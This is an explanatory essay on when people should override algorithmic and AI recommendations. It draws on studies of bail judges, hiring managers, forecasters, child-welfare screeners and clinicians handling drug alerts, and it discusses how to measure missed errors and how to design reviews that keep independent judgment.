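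According to the Association of Health Care Journalists (2024), reporters from the health news site STAT found that naviHealth told case managers to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the predicted days, and later within 1%. A press report in the AI Incident Database dates these targets to 2022 and 2023, citing internal documents, and says that staff who missed them faced discipline or dismissal. One former case manager told STAT that the company had fired her for missing the target and for falling behind on paperwork, so her dismissal can't be attributed to the target alone.

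For one patient in STAT's reporting, whose predicted stay was 16.6 days, a 1% margin is only about four hours. The Online Journalism Awards entry for the series describes an "overall target", which suggests that staff could balance long stays against short ones. A case manager with 20 such patients would have 332 predicted days in total and a margin of 3.3 days for the whole group. If one patient got an infection and needed four more days, the case manager would miss the target unless another patient went home early.

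UnitedHealth denies that the algorithm decides who gets care. It told Healthcare Dive that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan. A naviHealth spokesperson told KFF Health News that the tool helps with discharge planning and that its predictions "are estimates only".

That may describe the formal procedure correctly. A doctor can make the final decision under Medicare's criteria while the case manager who prepares the file is trying to hit a target. But some records suggest that the prediction was used in the decision itself. Ross and Herman, the STAT reporters, obtained the file of the patient with the 16.6-day estimate, whose insurer had hired naviHealth. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director cited the estimate when asserting that the patient no longer met the criteria. The file does not show whether the doctor would have reached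 the same conclusion without it.

Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging that it used nH Predict to deny care systematically. The Hospitalist reports that they also accuse the company of disciplining employees who did not strictly follow the predictions. In February 2025 the court dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith to continue. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations were true. UnitedHealth says the suit has no merit.

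The lawsuit is also the source of a widely repeated claim that the algorithm has a 90% error rate. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* explains that the figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and that, according to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and nobody would know how many of the other 9,980 were mistaken. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate across all denials could be much lower than 90%. Such a high reversal rate is still a bad sign, and a company could estimate how often its denials were wrong by reviewing a random sample of the cases that nobody appealed.

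An insurer has a legitimate interest in preventing needlessly long stays, and comparing stays with a prediction is a reasonable way to find cases to review. An employee who has to justify an override can satisfy a manager by explaining it well, but a good reason doesn't help an employee meet a target for agreement. Under a 1% target, a case manager who keeps a patient three more days because of a second fall deviates from the prediction as much as one who forgot to arrange the discharge.

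## When discouraging overrides improves decisions

Under NaviHealth's targets, every departure from the prediction counted as a failure. A milder version of that policy should improve decisions on average where most departures are mistakes, even if it also prevents some good departures and doesn't make anyone think more carefully.

Field studies have found workplaces where overrides were bad enough that discouraging them would improve decisions, and at least one where many overrides were well founded. The tools in these studies were scoring systems, questionnaires and statistical models, all from before 2021.

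### Bail judges against an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges heard in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm gave defendants points for factors such as prior convictions and age at first arrest, and recommended detention only for those with the highest risk of a new arrest. Judges could override it for any reason, and did so for 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

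It is hard to tell whether these overrides were good, because a defendant in jail has no opportunity to miss a court date or commit a new crime. To find out how the algorithm would have done alone, the researchers needed to know how people would have behaved if the algorithm had released them but the judge had not. They estimated this using the fact that the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random:

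1. Take all the defendants at or below a certain risk score, whom the algorithm would release if the cutoff were set there.
2. For each judge, compare the share of these defendants released with the share of those released who then missed court or were arrested again (the misconduct rate).
3. Fit a line through the judges' results and extend it to a release rate of 100%. This estimates the misconduct rate if everyone in the group had gone free.
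4. Repeat this for other cutoffs, then compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate.

Because of the last step, a judge would not look worse just for releasing more people than the algorithm did, only for choosing the wrong people to release.

About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and on average their choices raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, although that figure has a standard error of 14 points. Most judges still did worse when the researchers counted only new violent crimes or looked separately at defendants of different races and ages.

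The misconduct rate was 15.9% among the defendants whom judges released, and would have been an estimated 14.7% if they had released everyone. Since judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply a misconduct rate of only about 9% for the people they kept in jail. This is a rough figure, but it suggests that the judges were detaining people who were safer, on average, than those they let go. (Releasing everyone would still have led to more misconduct in total, because more people would have been free.)

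Results may differ in other courts. Ben-Michael (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a randomised trial of another pretrial risk tool and found that replacing the judge with either the tool's score or a large language model would have made decisions about cash bail less accurate. The studies may disagree because Angelova and colleagues compared the judge and the algorithm at the same release rate, which sets aside the algorithm's own cutoff. An algorithm can rank defendants well and still make poor recommendations if its designers set the cutoff badly. A rule that discourages overrides pushes judges towards the actual recommendations, including any that are wrong because of the cutoff.

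### What the better judges did differently

About 10% of the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants who were similar on the factors the algorithm used. Experience, gender, race and political party made no clear difference to whether a judge was in this group, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in it.

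The better and weaker judges seem to have differed mainly in how they used information that the algorithm ignored. Judges received a report that included such information, like the defendant's address and any warnings from a pretrial officer. The weaker judges were less willing than the better ones to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more willing to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, which did predict misconduct. They also set money bail more often, which required guessing what a defendant could afford.

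Weaker judges also overreacted to shocking cases. After a hearing for someone arrested for homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release, these judges' release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' release rate hardly changed.

Asking for reasons would not necessarily have separated good overrides from bad ones, because even for a bad override a judge could quickly type a respectable-sounding reason such as "out-of-state address". But because most judges were in the weaker group, discouraging all overrides could still have reduced misconduct if the overrides it stopped were no better than average. The court could not easily have exempted the better judges, since even with about 600 cases per judge the estimates were too imprecise to identify them reliably.

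These results also don't mean that introducing an algorithm will improve a court's decisions. *Man and machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of the research, concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Someone who trusts the algorithm might see these modest effects as a reason to push judges harder to follow it.

### Managers who hired against a test

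The bail judges usually decided before speaking to the defendant, but hiring managers can interview applicants, which ought to give them more useful private information. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 companies filling low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red. The companies encouraged managers to consider the rating but let them hire whomever they preferred.

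The researchers mainly measured how long workers stayed. Turnover was expensive, since the median worker left after 99 days and the companies paid for several weeks of training. Introducing the test increased the length of stay by about 25%.

Hoffman and colleagues counted how often each of 445 managers hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one went unhired, adjusting for the applicants available. Managers who made these exceptions at a rate one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed about 6% less time.

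In some cases, the researchers could check whether these managers had seen something special in the people they chose, because managers sometimes passed over applicants and then hired them a month or more later. Greens hired later stayed 14% longer than reds hired ahead of them. They stayed only 4% longer than yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance. In the six companies with data on output, there was also no sign that managers were giving up longer stays to get faster workers.

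The main weakness is that the data did not include job offers. If a green applicant turned down the job and the manager then hired a yellow one, this looked like an override. The result held among groups with at least as many green applicants as hires, which makes declined offers a less likely explanation but doesn't rule them out.

In this case, unlike in the bail study, people who overrode more often got worse results, so a company could restrict only the managers who make the most exceptions. Hoffman and colleagues suggest considering this, but warn that it might demoralise managers or hurt those with valuable information. They also think a manager's judgment may be worth more when hiring for skilled jobs.

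### Small and large changes to forecasts

Company sales forecasts provide evidence both for and against discouraging overrides. In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin analysed more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies based in Britain and observed meetings where managers approved changes to them. The smallest changes did little for accuracy and sometimes reduced it, and forecasters sometimes seemed to make them just to show they were doing their job. A consultant told the researchers that people changed more forecasts early in a meeting and fewer as they got tired. A product's place on the agenda is unrelated to its future sales, so this pattern probably reflects habit rather than private information.

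Large changes were usually improvements. Fildes and Goodwin explain that making one "takes some nerve", because senior managers may notice if it goes wrong, so forecasters tended to make large changes only when they had reliable information about a coming event. This risk discouraged changes without any form to fill in, and it grew with the size of the change, whereas a box asking for a reason takes about the same effort whether the change is 3% or 50%.

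At the three companies other than the retailer, the changes reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points overall. More than a third of upward changes should have been downward, apparently because forecasters were too optimistic. Allowing only downward changes would have reduced the error by more than 20 points. Banning upward changes would be unrealistic because forecasters need to allow for promotions, but asking for stronger evidence for upward changes might help more than placing an equal burden on every change. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) reported the same pattern by size and direction.

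Overrides are easy to misjudge, as the retailer's case shows. Its forecasters' upward changes appeared to double the average error, from 32% to 65%. But the forecasters were often estimating how much stock the shops needed to avoid running out, which should be higher than expected sales. Comparing their figures with actual sales would therefore have counted some of this intended extra stock as forecasting error.

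Fildes and Goodwin advise companies not to allow changes to forecasts without a recorded reason. This fits Goodwin's earlier experiment, in which requiring a reason improved accuracy. However, Fildes and Goodwin also observed that people can find an explanation for any movement in a sales graph, even a random one. A forecaster who believes such an explanation can easily record it as the reason for a change.

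### A faulty score on a child-welfare hotline

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a case in which people had good reason to disagree with an AI tool. Hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether to investigate reports of possible child abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county introduced a model that gave each report a risk score from 1 to 20. If the score for the predicted risk of a child being removed from home was 18 or higher, the tool recommended an investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decide against one.

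The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so workers had seen incorrect scores for some families. The researchers recalculated the scores and checked what workers had done when the tool was wrong.

Workers overrode 34% of all recommendations to investigate, but 43% of those that the correct score would not have triggered. They also noticed many cases where the score was too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of families whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. After investigating, the county offered services to more than half of the first group and 15% of the second, which suggests the workers had recognised real problems.

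The workers could do this because they had heard the call and could open the original records, which were still correct. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether newer staff would perform as well.

This evidence has limits. Workers still followed most of the mistaken recommendations to investigate, and below the highest scores they were not much better at noticing scores that were too high. The researchers judged the workers mainly against the corrected score, which could also be wrong about a child. In a 2022 draft of their bail paper, Angelova and colleagues point out that the hotline study cannot measure how much discretion improved accuracy overall.

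Workers still disagreed with the AI's recommendations even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override them. This requirement may even have improved their decisions by making them check the records before asking. But every worker was under the same rule, so we don't know how many good overrides it prevented.

### Useful private information and noise

People need more than private information to override well. Most of the bail judges had facts that the algorithm lacked, and still did worse than it. The hotline workers' information was more useful because it was directly relevant to the tool's mistake. A worker could see a family's history in the records when the model had counted it as zero.

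People also need to recognise when their information is useful. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2026), participants predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. They tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, giving the algorithm's the same weight whether or not they had important information that the algorithm lacked. This increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

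Suppose the algorithm predicts sales of 100, a forecaster predicts 140, and the forecaster always settles on 120. That may be too low if the forecaster knows about a promotion, or too high if the forecaster only has a hunch. Discouraging changes would help if the forecaster only has a hunch but do harm if the forecaster knows about a promotion, even though the change is the same size in both cases.

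Showing participants which factors the algorithm used reduced their error by 25%, probably because they could see whether it had already taken a fact into account. In another experiment, encouraging people to depart from the algorithm only based on private information reduced error by 34%. These methods target bad overrides more directly than a general burden on overriding does.

### Which overrides a burden removes first

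In the threshold model, if every override takes the same extra effort, reviewers first give up the ones they expect to gain least from. This works well if people are most confident when they are right, as the forecasters who made large changes often were, but badly if the people with the best judgment are also the most cautious.

In this invented example, there are two possible actions, and every wrong decision counts as a loss of 1. The expected gain from an override is the chance that it is right minus the chance that it is wrong.

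| | Cautious expert | Overconfident colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks the override has this chance of being right | 60% | 90% |
| Actual chance of being right | 80% | 40% |
| Expected gain, in the reviewer's opinion | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Actual expected gain | 0.6 | −0.2 |

If overriding carries a penalty of 0.3 for the reviewer, the expert stops overriding but the colleague continues, leaving the organisation with only the bad overrides.

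Nobody seems to have measured which reviewers are deterred when every override carries the same burden, but there are reasons to expect that junior staff are deterred more. They probably have more to fear from a manager reading their explanation, while a senior doctor can write "clinical judgment" and expect people to accept it. Yet a junior nurse who has spent six hours with a patient may know more about the patient's condition than anyone else.

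Some good reasons also take much longer to explain than others. A doctor can write "allergic to penicillin" in three words, but may need several paragraphs to explain why they think a pattern in five years of test results makes a standard dose risky. Requiring a reason therefore makes the second override more work, although a tool is more likely to have missed a complicated pattern like this than an allergy on the patient's record.

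### Can people tell when current AI is wrong?

Recent experiments suggest that people often can't tell when an AI recommendation is wrong. In the study of advice formats described earlier, participants' overrides did more harm than good, and the students in Tao's experiment accepted most of GPT-4.1's flawed suggestions when they didn't have to give reasons. Both experiments used short tasks in which participants had little private information, so professionals who know their cases well may do better.

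An AI's explanations don't necessarily help people decide when to override it. Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which an AI system read short biographies and predicted whether each person was a teacher or a professor. Participants overrode it 4.5 percentage points more often when its explanation highlighted words related to gender, such as "he" or "she", because they suspected bias. Those overrides were no more accurate than the others.

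Another problem is that people and AI often rely on the same evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who combines private information with an AI recommendation, sometimes badly. In this model, the benefit of the advice depends partly on how much it adds to what the person already knows. If a blurred scan misleads both a doctor and an AI, the doctor may treat their agreement as confirmation, although it adds very little evidence. Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found that radiologists failed to allow for this overlap and gave the AI too little weight relative to their own opinion. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), they concluded that, unless these mistakes could be corrected, it was usually best to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI.

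Field studies like the one on bail judges seem to be missing for current AI models. They would be valuable because a more accurate tool can make the same reviewer's overrides look much worse. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of a tool's mistakes and wrongly rejects 5% of its correct recommendations:

| Per 1,000 recommendations | Tool is right 80% of the time | Tool is right 98% of the time |
|---|---|---|
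| Right overrides | 120 | 12 |
| Wrong overrides | 40 | 49 |
| Share of overrides that are right | 75% | 20% |

The reviewer is equally good at spotting mistakes in both columns, but most of the overrides are right with the first tool and wrong with the second. Even with the second tool, stopping all overrides would increase total harm if accepting a wrong recommendation did more than about four times as much harm as overriding a correct one, because the reviewer caught 12 mistakes and overrode 49 correct recommendations.

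## What override records can and cannot show

An organisation can't tell whether its reviewers override too much or too little unless it knows how often they accept mistaken recommendations, and a log of override reasons doesn't contain that information. Organisations keep such logs partly to find faults in the tool, which is the purpose the Home Office gives for IPIC's menu, and partly to show that people really review its recommendations. Both uses depend on reviewers giving true and informative reasons. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from older drug alerts, which involved no AI.

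### Blank, vague and untrue reasons

*Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2007) examined 291,890 overrides at six US Veterans Affairs medical centres. When an interaction was "critical", prescribers had to type a reason, which went to the pharmacist who checked the order. But 53% of these overrides had no reason, possibly because the software accepted a press of the space bar as an answer. Raters with pharmacy training found a useful reason for only 20%. One common entry, "patient has been taking combination", did not say whether the patient had tolerated it, which was what the pharmacist most needed to know. When several alerts appeared together, prescribers entered one reason and the software attached it to all of them, so some reasons may have been meant for a different alert.

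At the two Saudi hospitals mentioned earlier, some overrides had no recorded reason, and many of the recorded reasons were uninformative. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that 43.3% of overrides had the reason "physician approved override", which only repeats that the physician overrode the alert. Clinicians typed 13,461 comments, 68% of which were nonsense such as "Gjgfh".

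A missing reason doesn't mean the decision was careless. Pharmacists checked 307 of the Saudi overrides against patients' records and judged 79% of them appropriate. For 70 of the 80 unexplained "other" entries in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, the researchers found a possible reason in the patient's notes, so the doctors probably had reasons and saw no point in typing them.

A sensible reason can also be untrue. The same researchers found that, of 121 appropriate overrides in which the prescriber chose "will monitor as recommended", only 43 were followed by the monitoring. Prescribers kept 21 of 35 promises to adjust a dose. The sample came from the prescribers who overrode most often, so others may have done better. Many of these prescribers may have intended to follow through and then forgotten, but an auditor who read only the log would have counted all 121 overrides as careful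 decisions.

A required reason that colleagues can see can discourage bad prescriptions and still be of little use to anyone who reads it later. Brown, Zelch and colleagues (2022), in *A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales Entered within Accountable Justification Interventions*, collected 560 reasons that primary care clinicians in Chicago typed in 2019, in response to prompts like the one that reduced antibiotic prescribing in Meeker's trial. The average reason was 29 characters long. Three physicians read the reasons without the patients' charts, and for 65% of them could not tell whether the reason justified the decision. "Kidney stone", for example, might be a good reason to prescribe an opioid or a poor one, depending on what else the patient had tried.

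### How the menu shapes the data

Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, compared the menus of override reasons at ten American healthcare organisations, which ranged from 3 to 100 reasons. Many organisations used one list for every kind of drug alert, so a doctor overriding an interaction warning could choose "patient is NOT pregnant". Users chose irrelevant reasons like this 84,911 times, about 4% of all reasons given. The true share of careless answers is probably higher, because a random click on a relevant reason looks just like an honest answer.

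Wright and colleagues suspect that many users choose whichever reason is at the top of the list, but they did not test this. Suppose 20% of users do so, and "will monitor" is the honest answer for 30% of the rest. "Will monitor" would then get 44% of the answers if it were at the top and 24% if it were further down, even though users' actual reasons were the same. An organisation could measure this effect by shuffling the list for each user.

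A catch-all such as "other" is the honest answer when the list doesn't include the real reason, but it is also the quickest choice for someone in a hurry. Removing it would make the data look more complete, but people in either situation would then have to choose a specific reason that might be false.

Menus also make organisations hard to compare. The most common type of reason across the ten sites was a promise to monitor the patient or take precautions, but only five sites had it on their menus. One site supplied about two-thirds of all the reasons, so the overall ranking depends heavily on what that site's menu included.

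In *Design and Evaluation of an Electronic Override Mechanism for Medication Alerts*, Russ, Chen and colleagues (2015) replaced a free-text box with a menu and made the override screen easier to use. The 20 prescribers in their simulation then gave more clinically appropriate reasons. This helps pharmacists interpret the reasons, but a prescriber can choose an appropriate one from the menu, such as "Will monitor as recommended", without meaning it.

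### Finding faults from a few good comments

An override log can help developers even if most of the reasons in it are useless, because one good comment may be enough to reveal a fault. *Cranky comments* (Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, 2018) provides the best evidence for this. A student at Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Boston, noticed by chance that doctors were typing angry remarks when they overrode alerts. The researchers then checked the 120 alert rules with at least ten comments and found that 62 were broken and another 13 needed improvement. Together these were more than a quarter of the 282 rules in use.

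One rule was supposed to warn doctors when a patient on digoxin, a heart drug, had low potassium or no recent potassium test. It also fired when the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed" (a spoiled blood sample) instead of a number. After doctors complained that the potassium level was normal, the group corrected the rule, and weekly alerts fell from 977 to 474.

The rules that attracted comments most often were no more likely to be faulty than the others. Signs of irritation in the comments were a better guide. Aaron and colleagues ranked the rules by how many of their comments contained words or punctuation from a list of these signs, and 16 of the top 20 were faulty, compared with about 12 expected by chance. The group now emails each day's comments to the team that maintains the rules. More recently, *Why do users override alerts?* (2024) used a large language model to summarise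 override comments, which could further reduce the effort of reading them.

In *Formalizing judgemental adjustment of model-based forecasts*, Franses (2006) argues that experts who adjust a model's forecast should keep a logbook of the original forecast, the reason for changing it and the size of the change. Suppose a model predicts 5% inflation, an expert lowers this to 4%, and inflation turns out to be 3.5%. The model was wrong by 1.5 points and the expert by 0.5, so the adjustment helped. If the expert had recorded only the final forecast, nobody could have compared the model's error with the expert's.

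A logbook also preserves experts' knowledge after they leave. If experts keep making the same adjustment for the same reason, the modellers can build it into the model. The Dutch government's economic forecasters had kept such logbooks since 1999. *Against Your Better Judgment?*, a 2007 survey of 149 forecasters, recommends that companies check whether their adjustments helped.

The actual inflation figure is published whether or not an expert changed the forecast, so everyone can see when the expert left a bad forecast alone. Many reviewers get no such feedback. A caseworker who accepts a mistaken recommendation, for example, may never learn that it was wrong.

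### The mistakes that nobody rejected

Comments can reveal an alert that appears when it shouldn't, but nobody can comment on an alert that fails to appear. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) found that missing alerts are particularly hard to detect. Similarly, if reviewers explain only their overrides, wrong acceptances are hard to detect because they look the same in the log as correct ones.

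In a hypothetical example, a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. Only two actions are possible, and the organisation starts requiring a reason for each override.

| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 60 | 30 |
| Correct recommendations overridden | 40 | 10 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 40 | 70 |
| Wrong final decisions | 80 | 80 |
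| Override rate | 10% | 4% |
| Share of overrides that are right | 60% | 75% |

Reviewers make as many wrong decisions as before, and they now catch 30 of the tool's mistakes instead of 60. Total harm rises by a quarter if a wrong acceptance does twice as much damage as a wrong override, and falls by a quarter if it does half as much. A manager who sees only the last two rows would probably be pleased, because they show that reviewers disagree with the tool less often and are more often right when they do.

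Real overrides also vary widely in quality. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* covered 23 studies of medical alerts, in which the share of overrides that experts judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%.

The developers might also wrongly conclude that the tool had improved, because they would find 60 mistakes in the log before the rule and 30 after it. The tool was wrong 100 times in both periods. If they then corrected only the 30 mistakes in the log, this would save reviewers some work, but reviewers would still make 80 wrong decisions on the same cases, because they had already caught those 30 mistakes. If the developers instead trained the tool on reviewers' final decisions, it would be trained to repeat the 70 mistakes that reviewers had accepted.

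This is the worst case. Often, one fault causes many mistakes, and reviewers catch some and miss others. At Partners HealthCare, a few complaints about potassium led to a correction that applied to every patient on digoxin. A log is therefore most useful when mistakes share a cause and some reviewers notice them, and least useful when mistakes are so plausible that nobody rejects them. Aaron and colleagues did not check the 162 rules with fewer than ten comments.

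Asking reviewers to explain acceptances would fill only part of this gap. A reviewer who hasn't noticed a mistake cannot report it, and many of Tao's students justified accepting bad suggestions with a few empty words. But an auditor could check a specific reason, for example by looking for an asylum claim when a caseworker has written "no outstanding asylum claim".

### Measuring what reviewers miss

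The easiest measure to collect is the time reviewers spend on each case, which many systems already record. It can show that a proper review was impossible. If reading a file takes at least five minutes and someone accepts 40 recommendations in an hour, that person cannot have read all the files. Less extreme times are harder to interpret, since a reviewer may have left the file open during lunch, and an expert may need only a minute for an easy case. If the organisation sets a minimum of five minutes, some staff will simply wait before clicking.

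Another measure compares reviewers' decisions before and after they see the advice. For a random sample of cases, the organisation hides the recommendation until the reviewer has recorded an initial decision. Suppose a reviewer initially disagrees with the tool in 20 of 100 cases and then switches to its answer in 15 of those 20. The tool has a lot of influence on this reviewer, but the organisation still has to find out how many of the switches were right. If 12 were, the reviewer is learning from the tool, but if only 4 were, the reviewer is deferring to it too much.

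Asking reviewers to record their own answer before seeing the tool's takes extra time on every sampled case, and the results can mislead in both directions. Reviewers who know the tool's answer comes next may put little effort into their own. Others may stick to their first answer to avoid looking inconsistent. The comparison also misses cases where the reviewer and the tool independently make the same mistake.

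Blind second review can find some of those. The organisation gives the files for a random sample of accepted recommendations to a second person, who decides each case without seeing the recommendation or the first decision. This is the most direct way to estimate wrong acceptances, but it requires reviewing many files when they are rare. In the example, wrong acceptances rise from 4.4% to 7.3% of all acceptances. A larger office with the same rates would need to review about 1,100 acceptances from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. At 20 minutes per file, that would take more than 700 hours.

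Second reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose they reviewed all 960 acceptances from the second period, caught 90% of the 70 wrong ones and disagreed with 5% of the 890 correct ones. They would flag about 108 acceptances, including about 45 correct ones, so a third person would have to settle the disagreements. If the file is wrong, as when the Allegheny County database returned zeros, a second reviewer who relies on the same screen may also miss the mistake.

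An organisation can also add deliberately mistaken recommendations to the normal queue and count how many the reviewers override. In the example, the share they catch falls from 60% to 30%, and about 40 planted errors in each period would give an 80% chance of detecting that fall. This takes much less work than reviewing 2,200 files, because every planted case contains an error, while most accepted recommendations are correct. The organisation must still write realistic errors and make sure that no planted recommendation leads to real action against a person. Using copies of closed cases reduces that risk.

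Planted errors can make reviewers look better than they are. The errors may be more obvious than real ones, and reviewers who suspect a test may check more carefully or reject more of everything. Someone who rejected every recommendation would catch every planted error, so the organisation should also count wrong overrides over the same period. Copying mistakes from the override log would test reviewers only on what their colleagues have already caught, so some planted errors should come from wrong acceptances found in blind second reviews.

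## Designs that keep independent judgment in the decision

An organisation whose reviewers accept too many planted errors can tell them to concentrate, but it can also change when they see the advice, what the advice contains, and how much work it takes to accept or reject it. Researchers have tested some of these changes in experiments. The argument for others comes mainly from the model of deviation costs.

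### Recording a judgment first

In one design, the reviewer studies the case and records an answer before seeing the AI's recommendation, then decides whether to change that answer. This is meant to reduce anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Disagreeing with the recommendation can still take more effort than agreeing, because the reviewer may have to explain why.

*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) tested this with members of the public and a statistical risk model. Of the participants, 1,156 estimated the chance that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again, and 732 estimated the chance that a borrower would default. Each prediction scored 1 minus the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so someone who always answered 50% would score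 0.75.

| Average score | Defendants | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| People without the algorithm | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| People who saw its estimate immediately | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Judgment-first group, before seeing its estimate | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| Judgment-first group, final answer | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Participants who answered each case before seeing the algorithm's estimate made the best final predictions in both tasks, though only by a small margin. Most of the gain over working alone was already present in their first answers, apparently because they had learned from the algorithm's estimates in earlier cases.

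Answering first also reduced a racial difference. Participants who saw the algorithm's estimate immediately deviated from it more harshly for Black defendants than for white defendants, by an average of 2.3 percentage points. The gap was 0.6 points in the judgment-first group. But this group was no better at giving the algorithm more weight when it was accurate and less when it was wrong.

Another group of participants started with the algorithm's estimate already filled in as their answer. Their accuracy did not differ clearly from that of people who only saw the estimate, so a preselected answer helped less here than in Goodwin's forecasting experiment.

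Professionals may respond differently. In *Who Goes First* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers immediately, and eight recorded their own before seeing them. When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists who saw its answers immediately reported that finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who recorded their own first.

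Part of this difference came from resistance to bad advice. On findings that radiologists seldom dispute, those who answered first were right more often when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and less often when it was right (94% against 96%). With so few participants, these differences could be due to chance. Overall accuracy was similar, at 90% for those who answered first and 91% for the others. In an earlier experiment with members of the public, Fogliato and two other colleagues had found no difference between the two orders.

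Both groups of radiologists spent about 190 seconds on each image, so answering first did not take longer. But those who answered first found the AI useful for only 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group, and rated it lower for speed and confidence.

These radiologists also changed only about 5% of their first answers that differed from the AI's. The AI was right on 94% of findings, the radiologists were right on 90%, and the two disagreed on 11%. Those figures imply that the AI was right in roughly two-thirds of the remaining disagreements, so the radiologists kept their independence partly by ignoring good advice.

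One reason may be that going back to a finished case takes effort. Another is that a recorded first answer can become evidence against the person who changes it. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice*, illustrate the problem with invented numbers for a hospital that uses AI to help read scans. The AI raises the average value of decisions from 0.18 to 0.40. But Lehner and Yeo assume that investigators identify 80% of the cancers that doctors miss because of the AI, and only 1% of those that doctors find because of it. Counting blame and credit reduces the value to the hospital to 0.15, so the hospital would do better without the AI.

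A log of first answers would make harmful changes of mind easier to prove, but it would also show the helpful ones. With the same numbers, the value would rise to about 0.51 if the hospital noticed 80% of all changes, helpful and harmful. An organisation that records first answers should therefore check how often changing them helped, rather than open the log only after something goes wrong.

Chatbots create a further problem because the reviewer may type a first answer into the conversation. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) examines how language models respond to clinicians' own diagnoses, including whether the models just repeat those diagnoses. If a model has already received the reviewer's answer, its agreement is not an independent second opinion, so the software should generate its advice without that answer.

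### Making people stop and think

Answering first is one kind of cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared three kinds in an experiment with 199 online participants. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

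- **On demand:** participants saw the AI's suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- **Update:** participants answered first and could then revise their answer.
- **Wait:** participants waited 30 seconds for the suggestion.

Other participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and some had no AI help.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
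| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to pause undid only part of the damage from wrong advice. Overall accuracy barely changed, which implies that participants were right about 5 points less often when the AI was right. The trade-off is worthwhile only where accepting wrong advice does more harm than rejecting correct advice.

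The three kinds of forcing did not clearly differ. A delay is the easiest to add to existing software, but a 30-second delay on each of 1,000 cases adds more than eight hours.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64). When the AI's advice was wrong, participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so an organisation that chooses a design based on users' preferences may choose the one that protects them least from wrong advice.

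The benefits also differed between participants. Buçinca and colleagues split them into two halves by "need for cognition", or how much a person enjoys thinking hard. When the AI was wrong, forcing helped both halves find the right ingredient. Only the half who enjoyed hard thinking more became clearly better at the whole task, which also required choosing the best replacement, and they still succeeded only 11% of the time.

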